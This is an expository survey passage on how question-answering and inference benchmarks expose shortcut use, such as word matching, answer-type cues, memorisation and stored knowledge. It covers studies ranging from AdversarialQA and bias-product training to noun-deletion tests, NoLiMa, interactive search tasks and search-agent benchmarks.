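Instead of targeting one cue, researchers can have people write questions that an existing model fails to answer, whatever the reason. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected the AdversarialQA dataset in this way:

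1. A crowdworker reads a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. A model trained on SQuAD answers the question.
3. If the model's answer has an F1 above 40 percent against the worker's, the model wins and the worker tries again.
4. If not, the question goes into the dataset.

The threshold is well below 100 percent so that workers can't win when the model's answer differs from theirs only by an unimportant word. Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions against each. Workers beat BiDAF on 59 percent of attempts and RoBERTa on 44 percent. The project cost about $27,000.

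A model can also get a question wrong because the question is badly written. Bartolo and colleagues therefore gave the validation and test questions to three other people and kept those that at least one of them answered correctly. This removed 12 percent of the questions written against BiDAF and 17 percent of those written against RoBERTa. The check did not cover the training questions, so some of those are probably flawed.

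Questions written against a model allow less word matching than SQuAD's. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57 percent of SQuAD questions but only 8 percent of those written against BiDAF. Both the model's presence and the instructions, which told workers to avoid words from the passage, contributed to this difference. Workers also wrote fewer "when" questions and fewer questions with dates, names or numbers as answers. Bartolo and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at answer-type matching.

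The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on different sets of questions.

| Training questions | Test on SQuAD | Test on questions written to beat BiDAF | Test on questions written to beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 26.7 |
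| All of SQuAD and 10,000 written to beat RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 45.9 |

Training RoBERTa only on questions written to beat it raised its score on such questions by 19 points but lowered its SQuAD score by 11. Adding these questions to the full SQuAD training set gave about the same gain without lowering the SQuAD score. RoBERTa still scored far below people, who got 73.7 on these questions. Questions written to beat BiDAF, a much weaker model, helped RoBERTa almost as much, which suggests that such a dataset stays useful for training after better models appear.

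Training on questions written to beat BiDAF could improve scores on questions collected the same way partly by teaching the model the workers' habits, so results on other benchmarks are more informative. On part of DROP, RoBERTa's F1 was 55.4 after training on these questions, compared with 39.4 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions, although DROP's designers had also used BiDAF to reject easy questions. On Natural Questions, whose designers used no such model, F1 rose from 62.8 to 66.9.

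Removing the shortcut helps only if the model can learn the skill from the questions that remain. After training on the 10,000 questions written to beat it, BiDAF scored 11.6 F1 on questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on 10,000 questions from SQuAD. Its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

### Training against a model that knows only the cue

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, kept the training questions and changed the loss instead. They first train a simple "bias-only" model that sees nothing but the cue, and then train the main model together with it. For each candidate answer, they multiply the main model's probability *p* by the bias-only model's probability *b* and rescale the products so that they add up to 1:

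combined probability ∝ *p* × *b*

The loss depends on the combined probability, but training changes only the main model. At test time, the main model answers alone.

A variant of the earlier example shows why this works. It has 100 questions with two candidate answers each, and the cue favours the right answer in 90 of them and the wrong one in the other 10. A main model that is still undecided gives each candidate a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the 90 questions contribute 90 × 0.5 = 45 towards following the cue and the other 10 contribute 10 × 0.5 = 5 against it, so the model learns the cue.

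If we add a bias-only model that gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, because the main model still gives every answer the same probability. The 90 questions where the cue is right contribute 90 × 0.1 = 9 towards following it, and the other 10 contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 against. These cancel out, so the main model can't lower the loss by copying the cue, but it can by learning to recognise when the cue is wrong, which requires the skill.

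Clark and colleagues tested the method on SQuAD passages with Jia and Liang's added sentences. The main model was a version of BiDAF, and the bias-only model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question. They also let the main model adjust how much weight the bias-only model gets on each question. The main model learned to set this weight close to zero, so the change had no effect until they added a penalty to the loss.

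| Training method | F1 with added sentences | F1 on ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Less weight for questions the cue solves | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Product of the two models | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Adjustable weight | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Adjustable weight with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 |

The best version gained 9 points on the misleading passages and lost about 5 on ordinary SQuAD passages. Some loss is expected there, because the cue usually points to the right answer.

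The gain is probably somewhat inflated. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its results on the test set, which they acknowledge is a weakness. They also made the bias-only model ignore pronouns and numbers, because the added sentences never share those with the question. This adjustment relies on knowing how Jia and Liang built the attack. Without it, F1 was 48.3 with added sentences and 74.1 on ordinary SQuAD. Suitable data for tuning such methods is scarce. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* lists the lack of public test sets aimed at particular shortcuts as one of the field's two main problems.

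To test answer-type bias, Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the TriviaQA training set, then tested the model on questions about places. The bias-only model received only the information whether a word belonged to the name of a person, a place or something else. Using it in training raised exact match on the place questions from 41.2 to 47.8 percent but lowered it on ordinary test questions from 59.3 to 57.7 percent. When they held out questions about people instead, exact match rose 4.7 points on those questions and fell 0.4 points on ordinary ones.

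The method has two limits that better tuning wouldn't remove. Researchers have to know the cue beforehand to build the bias-only model. And the main model learns little from questions the bias-only model answers correctly, which in effect shrinks the training set. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that makes the main model solve those questions too, but without the cue. They expect this to require closer control over how a model reaches each answer.

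## Whether large language models still use these shortcuts

Most of the models described so far learned from a benchmark's own training questions, but large language models usually don't. They get a SQuAD question in a prompt, so any shortcut they use can't be explained directly by a cue lowering the loss on SQuAD's training set, although they may have learned similar cues from other text. They can also answer in two ways that were hardly available to BiDAF, by already knowing the fact or by having seen the test question and its answer during training.

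### Stored knowledge and leaked test questions

A language model that answers "November 2014" to the question about when hackers got into Sony's e-mail system may have understood the passage or picked the only date in it. It may also remember the hack from news reports (stored knowledge) or remember the SQuAD item itself (test leakage). Adding a second date to the passage would no longer be a conclusive test, because the model could still answer correctly from memory.

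Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured the effect of stored knowledge on BioASQ, a benchmark of 1,519 yes/no questions on biomedicine that come with passages of evidence. They deleted the evidence and kept the questions. They scored each model by the probability that it leans more towards "yes" on a question whose answer is yes than on one whose answer is no, so chance is 50 percent. Without the evidence, five models kept between 64 and 89 percent of their margin over chance. GPT-4o scored only about five points higher with the evidence than without it, so its BioASQ score is weak evidence of how well it reads.

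The most likely reason models can answer questions without the evidence is that they learned a lot about medicine in training. The wording of the questions doesn't seem to reveal the answers. On recent test questions, a simple classifier that saw only the question's words got 64.5 percent right, while always giving the more common answer would have got 64.9 percent. Leakage of test questions into the training data doesn't seem to be the reason either. Without the evidence, models did about as well on BioASQ short-answer questions published after their training data ended as on older ones.

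Researchers can rule out recall by inventing the facts, as in CRiT-QA. They can also use text written after the models' training data were collected, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did in another part of their study.

### Judging sentence pairs without their nouns

That part uses natural language inference rather than questions about passages. The model judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from both sentences and checked how often models still chose the right label.

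In an invented example, removing the nouns turns the premise "The committee approved the budget on Monday" into "The approved the on", and the hypothesis "The committee did not approve the budget" into "The did not approve the". A human reader can infer little from what remains, but the hypothesis still contains "not". If a benchmark's writers often produced contradictions by negating a sentence, "contradiction" is a good guess.

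MNLI, a widely used benchmark, has this weakness. The writers of ANLI had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left less room for such cues. To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the share of each model's margin over chance that survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains after a drop, so 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to guessing. With three labels, chance is 33.3 percent. RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, fell from 87.8 to 72.8 percent accuracy, or from 54.5 to 39.5 points above chance. Its R is therefore 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

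| System | MNLI, intact pairs | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact pairs | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
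| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answer without writing out any reasoning first kept 36 to 72 percent of their margin on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo 3 models kept almost the same share on MNLI, although one is more than four times as large as the other.

Part of the loss occurs because models tend to favour one label when the nouns are removed, not because information is missing. The effect was weak in the OLMo 3 models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 percent of MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 52 percent of intact pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI would have been 22 instead of 49. They couldn't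 correct Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, whose scores for each label aren't available, so the 36 at the bottom of the MNLI range is probably too low.

R is also unstable for models that start barely above chance. OLMo 3 7B started only 18 points above chance on ANLI, so its R of 14 amounts to less than 3 points. Qwen3.8-27B gives a safer comparison because it started 42 points above chance on ANLI. Its R there was still less than half its R on MNLI.

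### Whether memory explains the difference

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognise its sentence pairs even without the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. At first, the model managed this for 43 to 70 percent of items in the sentence-pair benchmarks, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 percent, and was nearly the same for ANLI as for MNLI.
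- They measured how probable the models found each item's least likely words. OLMo 3 32B found those of ANLI's first two rounds the most familiar, probably because their premises come from Wikipedia.
- They searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word stretches of the benchmarks. They found the premises of 72 percent of first-round ANLI items but only 21 percent of MNLI items. Long hypotheses, which belong to the benchmarks themselves, turned up in at most 4 percent of cases.

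If memorization helped the models cope with the missing nouns, their scores should have fallen less on items whose premises were in the training data. In 80 comparisons, the average difference was under one point, and only 7 differences were statistically clear, some in each direction. The search covered training data for an earlier version of OLMo and could detect only exact copies, so it can't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks.

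To test the other explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. It labelled 54.3 percent of MNLI pairs correctly without seeing the premises. If language models use the same cues, removing nouns should reduce their accuracy less on the pairs the classifier labelled correctly. For OLMo 3 32B, accuracy fell 7.5 points less on those pairs than on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", accuracy fell more on those pairs. Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same reversal. The models accessed through company servers did not, and removing nouns reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 9.2 points more on the pairs the classifier labelled correctly than on the others.

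The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. The models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose labels all matched the intended one. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 that pair a sentence from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with one from its current version. The table gives R for the first two groups.

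| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
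| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their margin on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. The models can't have memorised these items, so memorisation can't explain the advantage. With about 150 items of each kind, the gaps of 4 to 9 points in four of the models could each be due to chance. The results with only nouns and verbs left are more convincing. If the cue-free items were simply more fragile, the models should have lost more on them here too, but all seven models tested lost less.

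The models can use these cues, but they can also answer without them, choosing the right label for 93 to 98 percent of the intact items that had no cues. Deleting the nouns also leaves strange text, and a model may rely on the word "not" there even if it doesn't in ordinary sentences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the test measures the benchmark as much as the model.

### The one model that reasoned first

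Grok 4.7, which can't answer without reasoning first, did better on intact ANLI pairs than on intact MNLI pairs. With the nouns removed from the pairs, it kept similar shares of its margin on both, 38 and 43 percent. This might mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is weak because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok on only 400 items per task, so a share of 43 percent could easily be ten points off.

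In the paper's own figures, Mistral Large 3 kept 36 percent on MNLI and 23 percent on ANLI. These numbers don't quite support the paper's claim that every system other than Grok 4.7 kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Mistral Large 3 is also the fairest comparison for Grok 4.7, because they are the only two language models scored without the correction for one-sided answers. The difference between them is smaller than the paper suggests.

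On the new items, Grok 4.7 behaved like the other models. It kept more of its margin on the MNLI-style items, and within that group it lost 22.7 fewer points on items the simple classifier could solve than on the rest. Reasoning therefore did not stop it from using the cues when the nouns were missing.

### Long texts that share no words with the question

Word matching could be especially useful to a language model when the evidence is one sentence in a long text. *NoLiMa* ("No Literal Matching"; Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by hiding a sentence about a character in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asking a question that used different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?"

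To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and connect this with the sentence about Yuki. Stored knowledge isn't enough, because the model can learn about Yuki only from the text. Modarressi and colleagues argue that many other long-text benchmarks repeat words from the question near the answer, some by design and others incidentally.

Models did well on NoLiMa when the text was shorter than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the models tested in early 2025 fell below half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, scored below 50 percent on the longer texts.

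Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words influence the next one. They suggest that this mechanism has more difficulty finding the right sentence in a long text when that sentence shares no words with the question.

Prompt length itself might also lower accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts with all the necessary information at the start, the question at the end, and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percent. Performance declined even when the filler was only blank space.

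However, this effect is too small to explain GPT-4o's result on NoLiMa. Adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered its scores by no more than 7 points on the four tasks that Du and colleagues gave it, while its NoLiMa score fell by about 30 points at a similar length. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and blank space is less distracting than NoLiMa's book text.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing two small models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering task, at the same lengths.

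| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

When the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 percent of its score on QA-1 and 53 percent on NoLiMa. Length alone can't explain that difference. But both models already failed most NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so they may often lack the necessary fact or fail to make the connection, and a longer text could make either problem worse. The results fit the idea that shared words help models find evidence, but NoLiMa changes both the wording and the difficulty of the inference.

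Text that resembles the question also makes the task harder. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the needed evidence in every prompt and added other passages, chosen either at random or by a search for text related to the question. The related passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the prompt got longer. Either word matching or confusion between texts with similar meanings would produce this result.

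### Asking models to cite the evidence

A correct answer on NoLiMa doesn't show whether the model found the hidden sentence. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) therefore numbered the lines of the text and asked models to cite the ones that supported their answers. In one example, line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. To answer "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", the model has to know that brandade contains fish. It earns full credit only if it names Stuart and cites line 1,284.

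One study tested eight proprietary and three open models on texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. Asking the models for citations often improved their answers. In texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 percentage points, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. Each length had only 16 placements of the hidden sentence, apparently with two questions each, so a 9-point gain is about three more correct answers. Still, the gains suggest that some failures under ordinary prompting don't reflect a fixed limit, since the same model could do better with the same text.

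In another version, Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence stating the linking fact, so the model no longer had to recall it. For the brandade question, this sentence might say that the dish contains fish. The table shows how often models cited each sentence.

| Model | Cited the sentence about the character | Cited the linking fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
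| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom cited the linking fact. They may have missed it, or they may have learned it in training and not needed the text. Either way, a correct answer from them doesn't show that they combined the two sentences.

Banerjee and colleagues then made the second sentence contradict common knowledge, so that a model had to follow the text over what it had learned. GLM-5.2's share of correct answers fell only from 79 to 72 percent, and its share of correct answers with correct citations from 73 to 70 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also kept most of their correct answers, though their citations got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Claude Sonnet models declined more sharply. GPT-OSS-120B already scored low before the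 contradiction, answering 28 percent of the questions correctly but supporting only 8 percent with the right lines.

Citations are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because a model can choose an answer first and look for a supporting line afterwards. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating a citation as proof of sound reasoning.

### Edited and reworded passages

NoLiMa's texts are artificial, and so are most of the altered SQuAD passages that researchers have used to expose shortcuts. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used changes that Wikipedia's editors had made for their own reasons. They cite a 2023 paper by Levy and co-authors among the earlier evidence that high-scoring reading systems depend on shortcuts. Their own test has three steps:

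1. Find a benchmark passage in the editing history of its Wikipedia article.
2. Replace it with the next version of the same paragraph.
3. Keep the questions whose reference answers still occur in the new version.

On SQuAD as a whole, the edits lowered the F1 of BERT and related models by at most about 1.5 percent. Wu and colleagues then collected the questions on which edits had misled these older models and gave them to large language models. On 234 such questions from the original SQuAD, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2 to 85.9 percent, Qwen2.5-14B's from 92.3 to 81.6, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 87.6 to 73.9. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer.

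Wu and colleagues conclude that the older models' errors carry over to language models, but some of those errors may come from flawed questions. People who checked 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 examples that had misled an older model judged 86 percent of them valid. If 14 percent of the 234 questions are also flawed, that is about 33 questions, which is more than GPT-4o's loss of 17. Flawed questions less easily explain the larger losses of the smaller models.

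It is also unclear which shortcut, if any, the edits disrupted. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5 percent of cases where an edit misled an older model, compared with 71.5 percent of cases where all the models still succeeded. Editing that sentence can remove words it shares with the question, which would make word matching fail, but it can also make the sentence harder to understand or change its meaning.

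On other benchmarks, the average loss across 13 language models ranged from 3.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to 22.2 percent on DROP. The DROP figure needs particular caution because many DROP answers are calculated from numbers in the passage. Editing one number can change the correct answer while the old answer still appears in the text.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed the wording more systematically, using a language model to replace words with synonyms in 1,000 SQuAD items while leaving the answers unchanged. The 23 models they tested lost 3.38 F1 points on average. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell 3.5 points from 89.5. Changing the sentence structure but keeping the words, such as by turning an active sentence into a passive one, lowered scores by 2.72 points on average.

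Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language. On SQuAD, the effects of substituting synonyms and changing structure differ by less than a point. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions without passages, where synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points and changes in structure by 1.64. Some of those synonyms damaged the question. One of the paper's examples replaced "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities".

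Kostić and colleagues reworded the SQuAD passage and question together, so the two may still share words, though different ones. The result therefore isn't a clean test of word matching either. A better test would reword only the question or only the sentence that contains the answer. The small loss does show that these models don't depend heavily on SQuAD's exact wording, which also counts against the idea that they simply recite memorised items.

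These two sets of SQuAD results can't be generalized to the strongest models of late 2026. Wu and colleagues tested GPT versions only up to GPT-4o, and Kostić and colleagues only up to small versions of GPT-5. Neither study compared the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Tests of newer models will need matched items with and without the cue, because a model can score well by defaulting to one answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found this with everyday decisions, such as whether an errand requires a car. Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice practically every time an unstated constraint applied, but it still made that choice 18 percent of the time after a small edit removed the constraint.

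## Hiding the passage so that the model must search it

In the tests described so far, the model never had to look for its evidence, even when the text was very long. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues turned SQuAD and NewsQA into interactive tasks, iSQuAD and iNewsQA, in which the model starts with one sentence of the passage and has to search for the rest.

### How the interactive task works

One of their examples asks, "What is the famous rock called that the Rhine flows around?" Researchers call a model in such a task an agent, because it chooses actions as well as answers. The agent takes four steps:

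1. It reads the first sentence of the passage, which is about tourism and wine-growing along the middle Rhine.
2. It searches for "rock" and jumps to the next sentence with that word: "Near Sankt Goarshausen, the Rhine flows around the famous rock Lorelei."
3. It stops searching.
4. It marks "Lorelei" as its answer.

The agent can also move to the previous or next sentence. A search takes a single word and finds only exact matches. After 20 steps, the agent has to answer from the text in view.

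Yuan and colleagues varied three settings:

- **Mode.** In easy mode, the agent can use all four commands: "previous", "next", search and stop. In hard mode, it can only search and stop.
- **Search words.** The agent takes them from the question, from the question and the text in view, or from the dataset's whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 words.
- **Memory.** The agent keeps the last one, three or five sentences in view. With a memory of one, each new sentence replaces the old one.

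The task is partially observable, which means that what the agent sees at any moment does not reveal the full state of its environment, in this case the complete passage. The agent learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out actions and adjusts its choices to increase the expected total reward,

E[Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward five steps away counts only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, as much as an immediate one. The agent earns a reward if the answer's words are in view when it stops. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that it has enough evidence. The correct date, for instance, might also appear in a sentence about something else.

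### Whether searching was harder than answering

The table shows the best result for each task and mode. The agent took its search words from the question in all four cases. The second F1 score covers only the questions where the answer was in view at the end. The last column is an estimate made by dividing the first F1 score by the second, assuming that the agent scored zero on the other questions.

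| Task and mode | Memory | F1, all questions | F1, answer in view | Estimated share with answer in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSQuAD, easy | 5 | 0.666 | 0.716 | 93% |
| iSQuAD, hard | 5 | 0.551 | 0.739 | 75% |
| iNewsQA, easy | 5 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 58% |
| iNewsQA, hard | 3 | 0.367 | 0.632 | 58% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that searching is the harder part of the task, because the second score is always higher and varies less between settings. But the second score leaves out failed searches, so it would be higher even if searching were easy. The estimated shares allow a better comparison, and they support the conclusion. On iNewsQA, failed searches lowered F1 by about 0.42, and wrong answers given with the correct one in view lowered it by about 0.22. In hard mode on iSQuAD, the losses were 0.25 and 0.19.

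In easy mode on iSQuAD, however, failed searches lowered the score by only 0.07, while wrong answers lowered it by 0.26. SQuAD passages are so short that an agent that remembers five sentences can have nearly the whole text in view.

### Whether hiding the text removes shortcuts

Yuan and colleagues wanted to discourage shallow matching, but they didn't measure whether their agents relied on it less. The design still allows word matching and answer-type matching.

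Searching for a word from the question is itself a form of word matching. In the Rhine example, the search leads to a sentence that repeats "Rhine", "flows", "around", "famous" and "rock". The only other names in the sentence are Sankt Goarshausen and Lorelei, and Lorelei is right next to "rock".

In hard mode on iSQuAD, agents that searched for words from the question reached 0.551 F1, while those that chose from the whole vocabulary reached at most 0.264. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of options, because an average question has about 11 words and so gives the agent far fewer searches to try. The gap therefore isn't evidence that the agents relied on shared words to recognise the answer.

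Easy mode doesn't require a search. *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2021), a follow-up study, points out that an agent can go through the whole document with "next", so it only has to learn to stop at the right sentence. It could do this by stopping at the sentence that shares the most words with the question, since in SQuAD that sentence usually contains the answer.

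Hiding text may even make answer-type matching easier. If the passage about the Sony hack contained a second date in another sentence, an agent that searched for "hackers" and stopped there would still see only one date.

The scores with the answer in view fit this concern. In easy mode on iSQuAD with search words from the question, F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.738 and then 0.716 as memory grew from one sentence to three and five. More sentences bring more competing phrases into view, which could explain the fall, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this. The questions behind each score also differ. By the same estimate as before, 75 percent of searches ended with the answer in view when memory was one sentence, compared with 93 percent when it was five. The additional questions may have been harder, which could also explain the fall.

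A clearer test would give the answering part of the agent the same questions with one sentence and then with five. Researchers could also add a distractor to the passage that repeats the question's words, so that a search for one of those words could lead to the distractor as easily as to the evidence.

### QAit: finding the answer in a text game

*Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2019) replaced the passage with a text game. In its task, QAit, the agent explores a simulated house by typing up to 80 commands and reading the game's replies. It then answers a question about where an object is, whether it exists, or whether it has a certain property.

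One question is "Is ghargh edible?" The agent goes to the kitchen, takes a red ghargh from the counter and eats it. The game displays a message that it wasn't bad, so the agent answers "yes". The name is made up so that the agent can't rely on prior knowledge of real foods.

The table gives accuracy on new games in which the house always has the same six rooms. The agents had trained on a practically unlimited supply of different games.

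| | Location | Existence | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best agent | 28.0% | 69.2% | 51.4% |
| Random guessing | 2.7% | 49.7% | 49.6% |

The agents answered every location question correctly when they had seen the object it asked about. Most of their difficulty with these questions was therefore in finding the object, as in iNewsQA.

QAit also gives direct evidence of a shortcut in an interactive task. Agents trained on only a few games got up to 100 percent of the property questions right in those games while collecting almost none of the relevant evidence. They had memorised which answer went with which question, and on new games they did no better than chance. Training on an unlimited supply of games prevented this memorisation, but the agents still didn't learn how to test an object's properties.

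Yuan and colleagues also removed the need to explore. They followed a route through each game that revealed the answer, joined all the game's replies into one document and gave it to Match-LSTM, an early neural model for SQuAD. It correctly answered 86 percent of location questions, 90 percent of existence questions and 93 percent of property questions. They take this as a sign that word matching is enough once the text is visible, but these scores don't show how Match-LSTM found the answers. The document also included the results of the right actions, such as eating the ghargh, so the model didn't have to work out what to try.

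### Search agents that already know the answer

Language models now often work as search agents, which query a search engine, read some of the results and repeat until they answer. BrowseComp (2025) tests them on 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. As in iSQuAD, the evidence is hidden at the start, but a language model may have already learned the answer in training.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often this happens by removing the search tools. Given four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. Across BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, six models averaged 38.9 percent. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) ran a similar test on 3,869 questions for search agents. Without retrieved text, a DeepSeek model exactly matched the reference answer on 36.7 percent of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.6 percent.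 The paper treats the DeepSeek result as a sign that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks, though general knowledge could also explain it.

To find out whether agents also rely on memory while they search, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries were based on the model's own reasoning, not on retrieved text. The paper concludes that agents often guess an answer and use search to confirm it.

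Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers removed all documents that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. On average, six models answered 6.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1 percent when they had no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* again attributes this to dependence on memory. But agents that trusted their memory should have kept the answers they already knew. The models may instead have followed the misleading documents, or declined to answer without support.

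LiveBrowseComp also introduces a benchmark of the same name, with 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the preceding 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2 percent of the questions correctly. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, each 14 to 36 points below its BrowseComp score. People solved about the same share of both benchmarks, 31 and 30 percent, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Much of it probably occurred because the models could rely less on stored knowledge. Not all of that knowledge is a shortcut, however, because knowing where to look is part of searching well.

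### Questions that need less evidence than they seem to

A search question usually gives several clues. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, describe when some of them are unnecessary. Let *C* be the set of clues and Ans(*P*) the set of candidates that satisfy every clue in a subset *P*. All the clues together leave only the correct answer *y*:

Ans(*C*) = {*y*}

If a small subset *P* of the clues also gives Ans(*P*) = {*y*}, an agent can ignore the rest. Suppose a question asks for a composer who was born in a port, taught in two countries and wrote an opera about a clockmakers' strike. If there is only one such opera, a single search may be enough to find the composer. Many HotpotQA questions have the same weakness.

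Deng and colleagues list three other risks. One page may confirm several clues at once, the question may contain a name or number that the agent can search for directly, or the model may already know the answer.

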